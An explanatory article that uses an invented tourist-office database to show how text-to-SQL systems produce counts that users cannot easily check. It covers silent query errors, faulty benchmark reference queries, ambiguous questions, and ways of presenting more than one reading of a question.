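# Checking a number from a database when the user cannot verify it

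## How a question becomes a number, and why the number alone cannot be checked

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query, an exact instruction that a database can carry out. SQL is the usual language for writing queries. The idea is old. *NLI4DB*, a review of the field by Liu and Xu (2025), lists BASEBALL and LUNAR among the first programs of this kind. Language models now do most of the translating, and companies offer these tools to people who never learned SQL. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that works on a platform with more than 3,500 users and about 70,000 datasets. An employee types a question and gets an answer within minutes.

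Some of those answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often looks like a right one. Someone who can read SQL can at least check the query for mistakes, but everyone else needs another way to decide whether to rely on the number.

### Tables, rows and a query

The most common kind of database keeps its data in tables. *Concepts*, a page in the manual for the widely used database program PostgreSQL, defines a table as a named collection of rows. Every row in a table has the same columns. Usually a row describes one thing, and each column holds one fact about it.

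Porto Claro is an invented city, and the database in this example is invented too. A tourist office uses it to keep track of places to stay in the region. The main table, `properties`, has one row for each place. Four of its rows look like this:

| property_id | name | type | city | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Hotel Miramar | hotel | Porto Claro | open |
| 102 | Pensão Aurora | guesthouse | Porto Claro | open |
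| 103 | Grand Hotel Claro | hotel | Porto Claro | closed |
| 104 | Hotel da Serra | hotel | Monte Alvo | open |

A second table, `rooms`, has one row for each room, with the columns `room_id`, `property_id` and `beds`. The `property_id` column links the two tables. Every room with the value 101 belongs to the Hotel Miramar. To count the beds in the city's hotels, a query must join the tables, which means combining rows from each that have the same `property_id`.

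A database's schema is the list of its tables, their columns and the links between them. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) also includes the rules on which values a column may hold. The schema doesn't contain the hotel records themselves, so it shows that `properties` has a column called `type`, but not what the tourist office staff have typed into that column over the years.

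The query for the number of hotels in Porto Claro is short:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM properties
WHERE type = 'hotel' AND city = 'Porto Claro';
```

`FROM` names the table, `WHERE` sets the conditions a row must meet, and `SELECT` specifies what to return, in this case a count of the rows. The database counts the rows in `properties` that meet both conditions. Of the four rows above, it would count two, the Hotel Miramar and the Grand Hotel Claro. The Grand Hotel Claro is closed, but it is still counted because the query has no condition on `status`. On the full table, the count is 240.

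### From the question to the reply

The user sees none of this. She types "How many hotels are there in Porto Claro?" and the software sends her question and the schema to a language model. The schema often doesn't give the model enough information. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sales table in which status 2 means a completed sale, which no one could guess from the column's name. Builders therefore often add sample values or notes. The OpenAI agent also uses past queries, descriptions by staff who know the tables, and the program code that fills them.

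The model then writes the query as text, and a separate program, the database engine, runs it. The engine applies the conditions exactly as written, without interpreting them, and for a simple count like this one, the same query on the same data always gives the same result. The engine returns a table with one row and one column, holding the value 240. The software passes this table to the model, which writes the reply: "There are 240 hotels in Porto Claro."

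A language model turns the user's question into a query, the database engine runs it mechanically, and the model puts the result into words. The engine counted rows that had certain text in two columns, but the user reads a sentence about hotels in a city. Whether the count answers her question depends on how well the model translated it, and the reply doesn't show that.

The answer's tone doesn't show whether the number is right either. Emma Tang, one of the engineers behind the OpenAI agent, told VentureBeat that the model often seems overconfident, choosing a table and starting the analysis. Her team now instructs it to spend longer comparing tables first. The agent also reviews its intermediate results, and if a faulty condition returns zero rows, it looks for the cause and tries again. This works when a result looks odd, but 240 looks plausible.

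### What has to hold for the answer to be right

Three things have to be true before the user can rely on the reply:

- The query matches what she meant.
- The query really ran, and the reply gives its result correctly.
- The data match the world.

Matching what the user meant is hard because a small error in translation can change the whole result. Deutch, Frost and Gilad (2020), in *Explaining Natural Language Query Results*, discuss a request for the organisations of authors "who published in database conferences after 2005". A system might apply "after 2005" to the year the conference was founded. It would then return a list of real organisations that answers the wrong question, and nothing in the list would reveal the mistake. Similarly, the user in Porto Claro may not have meant "rows of type hotel" when she wrote "hotels", and she may not have decided exactly what she meant.

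The condition about running the query matters because a language model writes the final sentence, and it can write "240" whether or not a database returned 240. The user therefore cannot tell from the sentence alone whether the query was run.

Even a perfect query can only count what someone has entered in the database. If a hotel opened last month and the tourist office has not added it yet, the count will be one too low, and inspecting the query won't reveal the error. Database researchers have long known this. Motro wrote in *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing* that it is frequently unrealistic to assume that a database represents every occurrence in the part of the world it models.

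These conditions can fail separately, and failures can cancel out. Suppose one mistake in the Porto Claro query adds twelve rows that don't belong and another drops twelve that do. The answer is still 240. Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, describe a milder case. A user with a table of Olympic Games asks what year Greece last held them, and the system correctly returns 2004. But the system considered several candidate queries, and the user can't tell which of those that return 2004 it ran. A query for the last Games held in Athens would give the same year, but would become wrong if another Greek city ever hosted them. This matters, Berant and colleagues argue, because people rerun queries as the data change, and a query that is right by luck today can return a wrong answer once new rows are added.

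Even if the user found out that Porto Claro has exactly 240 hotels, she would know that the number was right but not whether to trust the same query for the next town.

### Why a count gives the user so little to go on

*TAHOE* (2026), a paper on improving text-to-SQL systems, separates syntax errors, where the database rejects the query, from semantic errors, where the query runs but returns the wrong data. A syntax error produces an error message, but finding a semantic error takes either a known right answer to compare with or a person to check. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) write in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* that a query that fails is the safe case for people who don't read SQL, because the failure is visible.

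The dangerous error is a query that runs and returns a plausible result but does not answer the question asked. Alrashed and colleagues call these errors "silent failures" and warn that the wrong data often look good enough for the user to act on. The problem is not limited to beginners. The OpenAI engineers list several mistakes that "can silently invalidate results", including badly matched joins and unhandled empty values. They also show a query of more than 180 lines and note that it is not easy to know whether it joins the right tables.

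Silent errors can affect any kind of result, but they are especially hard to spot in a count. If the system had quoted a sentence from a guidebook, the user could open the guidebook and compare the words. If it had listed the hotels by name, she could look up a few of them, and she might notice a youth hostel in the list. But the number 240 has no parts to look up, and any 240 rows would produce it, including rows from the wrong city.

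Without some view of the query or the rows, the only complete way to check a bare count is to count the hotels again, so checking it can take as much work as producing it. Many other answers are easier to check than to produce. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. But it also notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes the same work as adding them, and that following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one's own.

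A count is also a stronger claim than it appears, because "There are 240 hotels" means both that 240 exist and that there are no others. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that it is typically easier to prove that a solution exists than that none does, because one example proves existence, while someone who has found nothing still has to ask whether they looked hard enough. Similarly, a user given the full list of 240 hotels could check whether each entry belongs there, but could not tell from the list whether any hotels were missing.

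The user can then judge the number only by whether it seems reasonable, and she asked because she didn't know the answer. She would probably doubt a count of 24,000 hotels, but she has no basis for choosing between 240 and 205. Ghosh, Razniewski and Weikum (2022), in *Answering Count Questions with Structured Answers from Text*, show how plausibility can mislead in both directions. An expert's query for the songs that John Lennon wrote for the Beatles returned 160. A user who had never heard of the Lennon–McCartney partnership would hardly doubt that figure, although it includes songs the two men wrote together. A user thinking only of the famous songs may reject 180 as too high, even if it is right.

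### Supervising work one could not do

The user's position is a small instance of what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. An older definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, is the problem of using limited human oversight effectively in training AI models. In practice, the term covers methods for supervising AI output that the supervisor could not produce or judge unaided. The field has made progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

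A competent database analyst could check the Porto Claro hotel count in a minute, so the task is not beyond human experts. That makes it useful for research, because researchers need to know whether an answer is right to test whether a method for checking it works.

Bowman and colleagues build on sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge the results at the end. In a first, simpler experiment, the team used existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable language model about hard exam questions and long stories they had no time to read in full. With the model's help, they beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points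 and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Text-to-SQL has the same layers: a user who can't read the query, a model that can write it, and an analyst who can determine whether it is correct. Zhong and colleagues, who had people without programming experience pick out correct queries indirectly, present their work as a contribution to scalable oversight.

Researchers usually test a system by comparing its result with that of a reference query written by a person, as the OpenAI team does with its agent. This method is good but imperfect, because the reference queries can be wrong. Zhong and colleagues re-examined 240 questions from Spider, a standard benchmark (the number is unrelated to Porto Claro's 240), and had to correct 61 of the reference queries that database experts had written. Alrashed and colleagues audited three benchmarks, including Spider, and traced over two thirds of the apparent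 failures of the system they tested to flawed reference answers. The correct answer can be established, but doing so takes more care than one might expect for questions this simple.

When researchers know the correct answer, they can measure well-calibrated trust, which is what matters to the user: relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this. If a system is right nine times in ten, a user who believes every answer will also be right nine times in ten but never catch an error, while one who believes none will catch every error but get no use from the system. A check helps only if it increases the difference between how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. A bare number gives them little basis for telling the two apart. In a study by Ghosh and colleagues, people shown only a count taken from web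 pages recognised 73% of the right counts as right but only 28% of the wrong ones as wrong.

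## Know the ways a count goes wrong

The invented query for hotels in Porto Claro returned 240. Suppose an analyst checks the tourist office's table row by row. Of the 240 rows, 210 are different open hotels, 12 are duplicates of those, and 18 are hotels that have closed. The analyst also finds 25 open hotels that the query missed because the table lists their city as "Pto. Claro". If the user wants the number of open hotels, the right answer is 210 + 25 = 235.

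The query wrongly included 30 rows and left out 25 hotels. These mistakes nearly cancel, so the count of 240 is only about 2% too high, although one in eight of the counted rows shouldn't be there.

### How each error gets into the query

The 18 closed hotels, the Grand Hotel Claro among them, got in because the query lacks one line:

```sql
AND status = 'open'
```

The question doesn't mention closed hotels, so the model has to work out that the office keeps them on file. People who write SQL for a living miss conditions like this too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports an audit of the reference queries in BIRD, a widely used benchmark. One BIRD database covers Californian schools and has a column that distinguishes schools from school districts. The annotators had marked that column as not useful, and at least five of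 their queries about schools don't filter on it.

The missing 25 hotels come from a condition that is too narrow. The database engine compares text character by character, so "Pto. Claro" does not match "Porto Claro". This line would match both:

```sql
AND city IN ('Porto Claro', 'Pto. Claro')
```

The model needs the second spelling to write that condition, but the schema doesn't show it, and a few sample rows may not either. A looser condition can count too many hotels. For example, `city LIKE 'P%Claro'` matches any text that starts with P and ends with Claro, so it would also count the hotels of a village named Pico Claro. Untidy values are normal in real data, and BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* warns that its databases often keep their original "dirty" format.

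The 12 duplicates got in because `COUNT(*)` counts rows. The table should have one row for each hotel, but 12 hotels received a second row, with a new `property_id`, when the office merged two lists. The keyword `DISTINCT` makes the engine count each different value once:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT name)
```

This works in Porto Claro because no two of its hotels share a name. In a city with two hotels called Hotel Central, it would count them as one. Alrashed and colleagues found a missing `DISTINCT` in BIRD. The reference query for the number of cities in Orange County, Virginia, counts rows, and it gives the right number because each city there has exactly one row. The same query for Loudoun County would return 36, although the table has only 16 different cities there.

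Empty cells cause another kind of error. SQL marks an empty cell as NULL, and comparing anything with NULL gives neither true nor false. `WHERE` keeps only the rows for which the condition is true. The invented office filled in every `status` cell, but suppose it had left 15 of them blank, all for open hotels with a single row. A model that wants to drop the closed hotels might write:

```sql
AND status <> 'closed'
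```

The symbol `<>` means "not equal to", so this filter removes the 18 closed hotels. It also removes the 15 rows with a blank status, which leaves 207 rows instead of the 222 most readers would expect.

With the original table, the correct query is this one:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT name)
FROM properties
WHERE type = 'hotel'
  AND city IN ('Porto Claro', 'Pto. Claro')
  AND status = 'open';
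```

It returns 235. Anyone who repairs only part of the original query ends up further from the truth than before:

| Repairs made | Result | Difference from 235 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | +5 |
| Remove duplicates | 228 | −7 |
| Remove closed hotels | 222 | −13 |
| Add "Pto. Claro" | 265 | +30 |
| Remove duplicates and closed hotels | 210 | −25 |
| Remove duplicates, add "Pto. Claro" | 253 | +18 |
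| Remove closed hotels, add "Pto. Claro" | 247 | +12 |
| All three | 235 | 0 |

If a user notices the closed hotels and asks the system to leave them out, she gets 222. She has corrected a real mistake, but her number is now off by 13 instead of 5.

### How a join multiplies a count

A join can do far more damage. Suppose the model connects the hotels to the `rooms` table, perhaps because an earlier question was about beds:

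```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM properties
JOIN rooms ON rooms.property_id = properties.property_id
WHERE type = 'hotel' AND city = 'Porto Claro';
```

The join produces one row for each matching hotel and room. If the Hotel Miramar has 40 rooms, it appears 40 times. If each of the 240 rows in `properties` has 40 rooms, the query returns 9,600. That number correctly counts the room records, but the reply would read "There are 9,600 hotels in Porto Claro." Using `COUNT(DISTINCT properties.property_id)` brings the number back to 240 but doesn't fix the errors already in that count.

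Joins can also lose rows. An ordinary join drops any hotel that has no entry in `rooms`, so the count will miss a new hotel if the office hasn't recorded its rooms.

Experts also get joins wrong. In Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark built on company databases, Jin and Zhu list four reference queries in which a join or similar operation duplicates rows and the query doesn't remove the duplicates.

### What a sense of plausibility catches

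Anyone who roughly knows the size of Porto Claro would reject a count of 9,600 hotels. They would probably also reject zero, which a query for `'porto claro'` returns on a case-sensitive system. But every number in the table of repairs, from 210 to 265, would look fine. A plausibility check only tests the size of a number, and the errors in the original query change which hotels it counts much more than how many.

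A faulty join can give a plausible number. If the user asks how many hotels have a four-bed room, a query that counts the joined rows returns the number of four-bed rooms instead. For example, if 60 of 240 hotels have 150 such rooms between them, the query returns 150 rather than 60, and 150 out of 240 sounds reasonable.

A user who doesn't know roughly what number to expect can miss even an enormous error. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) describe someone asking how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A reasonable query counts the rows whose location column names that state and returns 2, but the true answer is 213. The organisation had stopped filling in the location column years earlier, and the state now appears only at the start of each site's identifier. The example is illustrative, but it follows the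 pattern of cases they met in practice.

A safety officer who knows the sites would immediately doubt the count of 2, but a newcomer might not, since some chemicals are rare. Neither could find the cause from the schema, because the location column still exists and its name still describes what it once held. The people who maintain the data know that the column is no longer used, but a model can't get that information from the schema alone.

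### Which errors are most common

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors that four language models specialised in SQL made on 508 questions from Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of the Spider benchmark. They ran each model's query and the reference query on the benchmark's own database, then on dozens of small artificial databases with the same schema. They found 742 distinct cases, each a question paired with a model's query, in which the query's result differed from the reference result on at least one database.

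A difference between the two results doesn't prove that the model was wrong, because the reference query may be faulty or the question may have several right answers. An AI reviewer, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore examined the question, both queries, the schema and the conflicting results for each case. It labeled the cases in two separate passes. For the second, the cases were regrouped and the list of labels was reversed. The passes agreed on 89.5% of the cases, and a third run settled the other 78. The reviewer attributed 288 cases to a real error by the model and 213 to a suspected fault in the reference query. It labeled 184 questions too vague to decide and attributed the remaining 57 cases to the artificial data or the method of comparison.

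The 288 errors break down as follows. The examples are invented.

| Error | Cases | What it could look like in Porto Claro |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter | 129 | The query includes closed hotels |
| Wrong join | 44 | The query counts a hotel once for each room |
| Wrong aggregate | 31 | The query adds up beds instead of counting rooms |
| Wrong grouping | 30 | A count of rooms per hotel merges two hotels with the same name |
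| Wrong set operation | 26 | Asked for towns with both hotels and hostels, the query lists towns with either |
| Wrong order or limit | 19 | The query returns the smallest hotel instead of the largest |
| Wrong projection | 9 | The query returns a hotel's number instead of its name |

Wrong filters make up 45% of the errors, about three times as many as wrong joins. A wrong filter often changes a count modestly, so a user who relies on plausibility may miss it.

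In 65 of the 288 cases, the wrong query returned the same result as the reference query on the benchmark's own database, and the error showed up only on the artificial databases. Those 65 include 24 of the 30 wrong groupings but only 3 of the 44 wrong joins. A query that groups hotels by name works until two hotels have the same name, whereas a wrong join usually changes the result immediately.

The breakdown is a rough guide to counting errors, because its questions cover all kinds of requests and the models are fairly small ones from a single family, Alibaba's Qwen. Duplicates probably matter more for counts than the table suggests, since a repeated row may be harmless in a list but changes the answer in a count. In 25 cases the model's result differed from the reference only in how often rows were repeated, and the reviewer called none of them an error.

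The labels are also uncertain. At least one pass marked 45% of the 742 cases as borderline, and human experts tested only the label for faulty reference queries. In a separate check, two SQL experts judged the answers of two models without seeing the reviewer's labels. They considered 37% and 36% of the collected answers wrong, close to the reviewer's 35%. This supports the total but not the split by type. They also found errors in 18% and 15% of the answers that had matched the reference on every database, and none of those answers are among the 288 cases.

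### How often the best systems are wrong

Most published scores measure execution accuracy, the share of questions for which a system's query returns the same result as the reference query on the same database. Comparing results gives credit for every equivalent way of writing a query.

On BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark with more than 12,000 questions over 95 databases, data engineers and database students score 92.96%, and the best AI systems are catching up. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported a score of 80.04% for Google's system, about 73% for GPT-5.5 and 71% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top of the leaderboard had reached 82% by late August, and that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra do slightly better, at around 85%. Taken at face value,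 these latest scores mean that the best systems get roughly one question in six wrong.

Those scores are hard to take at face value, because a wrong query can match the reference by luck. Liu and colleagues made single changes to reference queries, such as dropping a condition or a `DISTINCT`, and kept the 832 altered queries that gave a different result on at least one test database. On the benchmark's own databases, 7% of them still gave the same result as the reference. The problem can be much worse with a model's own mistakes. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) reports an average false-positive rate of 32.8% when a model was rewarded for matching results, where a false positive is a wrong query whose result happens to match. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that some errors appear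 only when the data contain duplicates or empty cells, and a single test database may have neither in the right place.

A faulty reference query distorts the score in a different way. If a benchmark used the original Porto Claro query as its reference, it would mark the correct answer of 235 wrong and give the point to a system that repeated all the query's mistakes. Venkat and Anjali saw right answers fail for smaller reasons, such as giving 0.83 where the reference had 83%. When results had to be identical, only 54.2% of their system's answers on BIRD were marked correct.

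Jin and Zhu found mistakes in 52.8% of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD. An AI agent flagged suspicious cases, and people made every final decision. The 52.8% includes vague questions and wrong background notes as well as faulty queries. The share of faulty queries alone is lower. One corrected edition of the same set changes 26.5% of the reference queries. On Spider-Realistic, Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query.

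Jin and Zhu tested how annotation errors affect scores by correcting the 48 flawed questions in a set of 100 from BIRD and running 16 systems on both versions. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Others dropped by up to nine places. On 12 questions, correcting only the reference query changed the mark on CHESS's answer from wrong to right. In five of these, the annotators had left out `DISTINCT` inside a `COUNT`. Another system lost credit on two of these questions after the correction because it had also omitted `DISTINCT`.

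Models can pick up such habits in training. Zhu and colleagues audited 2,500 examples from BIRD's training set and found that 52.1% of the reference queries were incorrect. They corrected the examples and used them to train Kimi-K2.6, an open model, with rewards that also checked the logic of the query. Zhu and Choi report that the trained model scores 93.8% on the fully corrected Mini-Dev with a single query, and 94.2% when it writes 16 queries and takes the most common result. When only the reference queries are corrected and the questions remain vague, it scores 91.4% and 93.0%. The model matches or slightly exceeds the human mark, but the people answered a different set of BIRD questions, which had not been corrected in the same way. The lowest measured error rate on BIRD questions is therefore about 6 to 9%.

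Spider 2.0 is closer to what large companies have, with databases that often contain more than 1,000 columns and queries that can exceed 100 lines. In May 2026, the two highest scores for the Snow version on the leaderboard of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* were 90.31% and 86.28%. Scores depend heavily on the agent used to run the model. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 26% with the benchmark's basic agent and 61% with a more elaborate one. It is unclear how far to trust the top scores, because Jin and Zhu found mistakes in 62.8% of the 121 Snow questions with public reference queries. In seven of those questions, a system passes only if it removes quotation marks that the question never mentions. The maintainers updated the reference queries two months after the version that Jin and Zhu checked, and a comparable audit of the new ones would show whether the 90% score is reliable.

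The Porto Claro question is much simpler than most of these, but systems still get simple questions wrong. The system that Alrashed and colleagues tested disagreed with the reference on 36% of BIRD's simple questions and 52% of its challenging ones, though faulty references caused some of the disagreements in each group. BIRD also supplies written hints about what the data mean. But the tourist office never wrote down that some of its staff abbreviate "Porto", so a system that does well on BIRD could still miss the 25 hotels.

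## Settle which question the number answers

The corrected query for Porto Claro returns 235 hotels. The invented city also has 35 aparthotels, which let furnished flats by the night and have a reception desk like any hotel. The tourist office gives them a type of their own, so the query leaves them out. Including them takes one change:

```sql
WHERE type IN ('hotel', 'aparthotel')
```

All 35 are open and have one row each, so the count rises to 270.

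Both numbers are right. A conference organiser who needs beds for her guests probably wants 270. A firm that sells breakfast supplies to hotels may want 235, since aparthotel guests tend to make their own breakfast. Someone studying the city's hotel buildings might also count the 18 closed hotels, which gives 253, or 288 with the aparthotels.

An open choice is a decision about how to compute the answer that the question's wording doesn't settle. The analyst found the duplicates and the odd spelling of the city's name by looking at the table, but she can't learn from it whether the user counts an aparthotel as a hotel.

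Real questions have the same problem. Xu and colleagues give an example from BIRD in which someone asks for the schools in Riverside. Riverside appears in the database's district, city and county columns. Filtering on the district returns 6 rows, on the city 7 and on the county 60.

Trained analysts make different choices too. Xu and colleagues list a project in which 29 research teams analysed the same data on referees and players' skin tone. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. In another of their cases, an influential study found that economies with high public debt shrank by 0.1% a year. The study averaged growth within each country first, so a single year from New Zealand counted as much as decades from another country. Other economists corrected the data, gave each year equal weight, and found growth of 2.2% a year.

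### An average with two right answers

The debt study's result depended on the method of averaging, and the same choice can arise in a question that sounds clear. Suppose a shop rents out two films for $6 each, one for two days and the other for six days. What is the average rental price per day?

One way is to average the two films' daily prices, $3 and $1, which gives $2.00. The other is to divide the average price, $6, by the average rental period, four days, which gives $1.50. The first method gives each film equal weight. The second spreads the total price of $12 over all eight rental days, so the film with the longer rental has more influence.

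Xu and colleagues ran both calculations on a sample database of a film rental business, grouping the films by age rating. The first method gives 0.668 for films rated G, 0.662 for R and 0.642 for PG. The second gives 0.597, 0.616 and 0.600, respectively. G-rated films are the most expensive of the three by the first method and the cheapest by the second.

They asked the question of two of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. All four averaged the daily prices. Sonnet and Luna mentioned another method, but only Sonnet supplied the query for it.

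### Three requests that differ in one phrase

A model may leave out the second answer because it can't compute it, or because it can but doesn't report it. A stronger model might solve the first problem, and changing how the software uses the model may be enough to solve the second. Xu and colleagues designed a test called SpecBridge to tell the two apart.

Each test consists of three requests that differ in only one phrase. In the film example, one request specifies "the average of each film's daily price", another specifies the average price divided by the average duration, and the third, the open request, just says "average rental price per day". For Porto Claro, the three would ask for hotels excluding aparthotels, hotels including aparthotels, and just "hotels".

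If a model gets a specific request wrong, it can't compute that reading. If it answers both specific requests correctly but gives only one reading of the open request, it has failed to report the other. The specific requests also help identify a model that always offers alternatives, because offering them in response to a specific request counts as a false alarm.

To find realistic choices, the team looked for BIRD and Spider questions that a model got wrong as worded but right when given an exact description of the reference query. The wording had caused these failures, sometimes by leaving a choice open. The team then generated new queries on 12 existing databases and had Claude Opus 5.5 apply one such choice to each and write the three requests. Code and two model reviewers passed 307 sets. Two authors read these without seeing any results and kept the 232 in which a reasonable analyst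 could mean either reading. The final 204 involve types of choice that the reference queries in BIRD and Spider settle in different ways.

The largest group, 61 tests, is about the level at which to average. Another 47 are about what to count, such as rows or distinct things, and 42 are about whether a cutoff includes the cutoff value. The rest are about missing values (29), ties (24) and, in one case, a negation.

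The models had instructions to state any important assumption that the request didn't settle and to add queries for other readings. Even so, among the tests where a model answered both specific requests correctly, Sonnet returned both readings of the open request in 58%, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Haiku in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. Across all 204 tests, the models mentioned the choice of reading in 38% to 70%.

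The models were mostly able to do better. They answered 80% to 98% of the specific requests correctly. When a model missed a reading of an open request, it could compute that reading when asked in 72% to 94% of cases. False alarms, where a model called a settled choice open, occurred in at most one of 204 responses per model.

Counting was among the weaker areas. Sonnet returned both readings in 68% of the averaging tests it could compute, but in only 43% of those about what to count. For ties, it did so in one test in 22. In these cases, the choice between readings is made in a `COUNT` or a `LIMIT`, which caps how many rows a query returns, and nothing in the user's request points to that choice.

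Running the question again doesn't help much. On 55 of the tests, the researchers had each model write five queries without explanations, and no model produced both readings in more than 14 of them. Five identical answers may only mean that the model chose the same reading each time.

A user also can't learn the models' habits and correct for them. In the tests on ties and counting, the models usually took the reading used in most BIRD and Spider references, but on real BIRD questions about the same things, they more often took the opposite one. However, when a model stated which reading it had used, the statement matched its query at least 99% of the time. It is therefore worth asking which reading a number is based on, although the model may not mention that another was possible.

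### Words with more than one meaning

The 204 tests cover choices about calculation, whereas the aparthotel question is about which values in the `type` column the word "hotels" refers to. Xu and colleagues left questions about word meaning out of their tests because code can't derive a word's other possible meanings from a reference query.

Two earlier benchmarks come closer. AmbiQT takes questions from Spider and makes them ambiguous by altering the schema, for example by adding a second column whose name means the same as the first. It checks whether both correct queries appear among a system's top five. AMBROSIA, by Saparina and Lapata, has questions written by people and databases generated for them. In some of its questions, it is unclear which column or value a phrase means, as with "hotels". Others have ambiguous grammar. In an invented example, "hotels and hostels with a pool" may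 or may not require the hotels to have a pool.

Xu and colleagues ran their four models on 120 of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions. Even when a model answered every clear version of a question correctly, it returned all the readings of the ambiguous version only 12% to 28% of the time. On the vague questions, the models could compute about half of the readings they missed. So if a model leaves out one reading of a word like "hotels", a user who spells out that reading would get the right number only about half the time.

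### Right answers that benchmarks mark wrong

Open choices also affect benchmark error rates, because a benchmark usually accepts only one answer. Xu and colleagues took 664 BIRD questions that leave a choice open and changed each reference query to follow the other reading. The result changed for 156 of them, or about one in ten of all the questions in the part of BIRD they came from.

They then checked by hand which questions allow both readings and settled on 79. BIRD's scoring marked 25% of the four models' answers to these questions correct. Accepting either reading raised the figure to 57%.

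Some of those second readings look more like mistakes in BIRD than reasonable interpretations. One question asks how many banned cards have a white border. The reference query returns 258, the number of rows after a join, although only 89 different cards meet the description. Another asks how many patients with a normal result on a certain test are male, and the reference query counts 1,924 lab records belonging to 45 patients. Xu and colleagues treat these questions as ambiguous, but few people who ask about patients want a count of lab records. Jin and Zhu's audit of BIRD treated missing `DISTINCT`s as mistakes. The jump from 25% to 57% therefore probably reflects both real ambiguity and faulty reference queries. Either way, the models' scores understate how often they were right on these questions.

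### What a system can do about an open choice

A system that detects an open choice can respond in several ways, each of which leaves the user in Porto Claro with something different to do:

| Response | What she sees | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No number, perhaps with suggested rewordings | Work out what was unclear and ask again |
| Ask | "Should I count aparthotels?" | Reply, then wait for the number |
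| Answer one reading and state it | "235 hotels, not counting aparthotels" | Notice the condition and ask for the other number if she needs it |
| Answer every reading | "235 hotels, or 270 with aparthotels" | Pick the number that fits |

Commercial products use the first three. According to Xu and colleagues, who worked from the companies' documentation, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects a question that its classifier marks as ambiguous and offers alternatives. Databricks' Genie asks a clarifying question if the people who set it up have configured it to. When these assistants answer, they answer one reading of the question and state which reading they used.

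Refusing to answer and asking which reading she means both keep the user from misreading a number, but they interrupt her before she knows whether the choice matters. If Porto Claro had no aparthotels, both readings would give 235 and asking would waste her time. This may happen often, since the other reading gave the same result in 508 of the 664 open BIRD questions.

She may also be unable to answer a clarifying question. She may never have thought about aparthotels, and she can't tell from the question whether including them would add two to the count or two hundred.

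It is quicker to answer one reading of the question and state which one, and for many users that will be enough. But the user has to notice a short condition next to a number she may be about to copy into a report. A condition such as "not counting aparthotels" also doesn't show whether the other reading would change the number by 1 or by 35.

Giving all the answers avoids these problems if the system can tell when there is more than one. The idea of showing users several interpretations is at least as old as NaLIR, a 2014 system that settled easy ambiguities by itself and offered users a choice on the hard ones. Xu and colleagues propose a method for current models called Decide-Then-Answer:

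1. The model lists the possible readings of the request and writes each one out as a complete request. If it finds only one, it answers that and stops.
2. If it finds more, it writes a query for each in a separate call, up to a limit of four.
3. The database runs the queries. The software drops any that fail and shows identical results only once.
4. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives.

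For Porto Claro, the user would see both 235 for hotels alone and 270 for hotels with aparthotels in the list. If the two queries had returned the same number, she would see it once and would not need to think about aparthotels.

The team compared Decide-Then-Answer with the other responses, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. On 111 of the team's own open requests, it returned both readings for 78 with Sonnet and 62 with GPT-6 Sol. Giving a single answer scored zero because it never returns both. On 90 new ambiguous questions from AMBROSIA, Decide-Then-Answer found every reading for 32 with Sonnet and 37 with GPT-6 Sol, compared with 9 and 8 for the single answer. Its accuracy on clear requests did not drop noticeably.

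Checking first whether a request is ambiguous helps the system answer clear requests correctly. An older method by Saparina and Lapata lists and answers readings without this check. Compared with Xu and colleagues' method, it found every reading for about 8 percentage points more of the AMBROSIA questions, but the share of its queries for clear questions that were correct was 19 points lower. It also needed nearly three times as many model calls. When Xu and colleagues added the check to the older method, the share of correct queries for clear questions rose by 14 points, and the method still found about as many readings.

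To estimate the work for the user, they simulated a user who has one reading of the question in mind and states it in a second message if the first reply doesn't show it. On AMBROSIA, with one question in five ambiguous, Decide-Then-Answer needed 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question, and 15 fewer than giving a single answer. On the team's own requests, the differences were 41 and 22 turns. The simulated user also got the right answer more often, partly because when the first reply already contains it, no second reply is needed that could be wrong.

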